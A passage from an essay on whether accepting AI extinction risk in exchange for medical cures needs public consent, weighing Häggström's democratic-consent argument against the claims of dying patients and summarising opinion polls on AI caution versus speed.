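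A Faust parameter also doesn't establish other people's consent, because Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself but not for his neighbours. Doctors ask each patient for consent, but Häggström admits that this rule doesn't carry over well to a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead, but without one, some people would bear a risk they had refused. He instead asks for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

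His 2026 reply to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!*, sets a more specific test, the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He calls Bostrom's silence on consent elitist, and thinks Bostrom's models misjudge what people want. He believes the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. That is a guess, and he accepts that it would be hard to build people's real preferences into such a model.

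People who are dying could also complain that nobody asked for their consent to a pause, and a majority of healthy voters might choose a delay that these patients would not survive. The man who challenged Piper on Twitter spoke up for such patients. Barnett makes the related point that society-wide caution usually requires coercion, and he would start from a presumption of liberty.

Supporters of a pause can answer that the disease, not the pause, kills these patients, and that nobody has a right to a cure that doesn't exist yet. A scientist who retires early doesn't wrong the people she might have cured. But a government that stops willing scientists from working is more like someone who keeps a surgeon out of the operating theatre, and it owes patients a very good reason for doing so.

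The danger to other people can be such a reason. A dying patient may take an experimental drug because the risk is mostly her own, but she could not insist on a treatment with a 5% chance of killing everyone in the hospital. She can consent only for herself, and people are usually not free to seriously endanger others who have not agreed to it. The complaint of the sick therefore does not cancel Häggström's, but it does mean that a pause also needs democratic approval, and that patients have a strong claim to a say in its length and to faster medical research while it lasts. That claim would be stronger under some ethical views, which give extra weight to the old and sick.

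Even a fair vote would leave out young children and people not yet born, who cannot give informed consent. Voters who change their minds can end a pause in AI development, though too late for anyone who died during it, whereas extinction would be irreversible.

### What surveys have asked

No published survey seems to measure directly how much extinction risk people would accept in return for cures. The closest questions are about safety versus speed. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports one from that year's Axios Harris poll, and Gallup asked another in a nationally representative survey. Before the 2024 election, TIME reported a third from a polling group called AIPI. Public First asked Americans to choose between responsible development and staying ahead of countries such as China.

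| Source | Cautious option | Fast option | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Go slowly and get AI right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs | Speed up breakthroughs, even at the price of mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Gallup | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
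| TIME | Slow AI down because it could cause a catastrophe | Speed AI up | 82% | 8% |
| Public First | Develop AI responsibly, even if countries like China take the lead | Stay at the technological frontier | 35% | 43% |

Americans strongly prefer caution when the only stated downside is slower progress. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the rules. But when caution might mean falling behind China, more people choose staying at the frontier. Pollsters might see a similar shift if they described a delay as a later cure for a relative's cancer. "Breakthroughs" is much vaguer, and "mistakes" could mean anything from a wrong answer to human extinction.

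The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults want slow, heavily regulated development. According to its summary, 64% want an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Extinction and the replacement of humans were among the top reasons people gave for not developing it. These questions do not cover what patients would lose.

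In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read people's medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than a person. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a human, and 14% wanted only a human. But a misread scan harms one patient, so the answers are weak evidence of what risk people would accept for the whole world.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate the risks and benefits of many possible developments separately, so nobody had to trade one for another. The average risk score was 57% for AI that humans can no longer control, 67% for AI that supervises people's private lives, and 68% for misuse by criminals.

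A direct survey would need careful wording. A comment on the LessWrong post *My hobby running deranged surveys* suggests that people's willingness to live longer depends on whether the question makes them think of frailty or of lasting health. Researchers could describe the health benefit precisely, vary the extinction risk and the length of the delay, and compare seriously ill people with healthy ones. They would also need to survey people outside the United States, which has only about 4% of the world's population.

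Elections of the kind Häggström wants seem a long way off. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.
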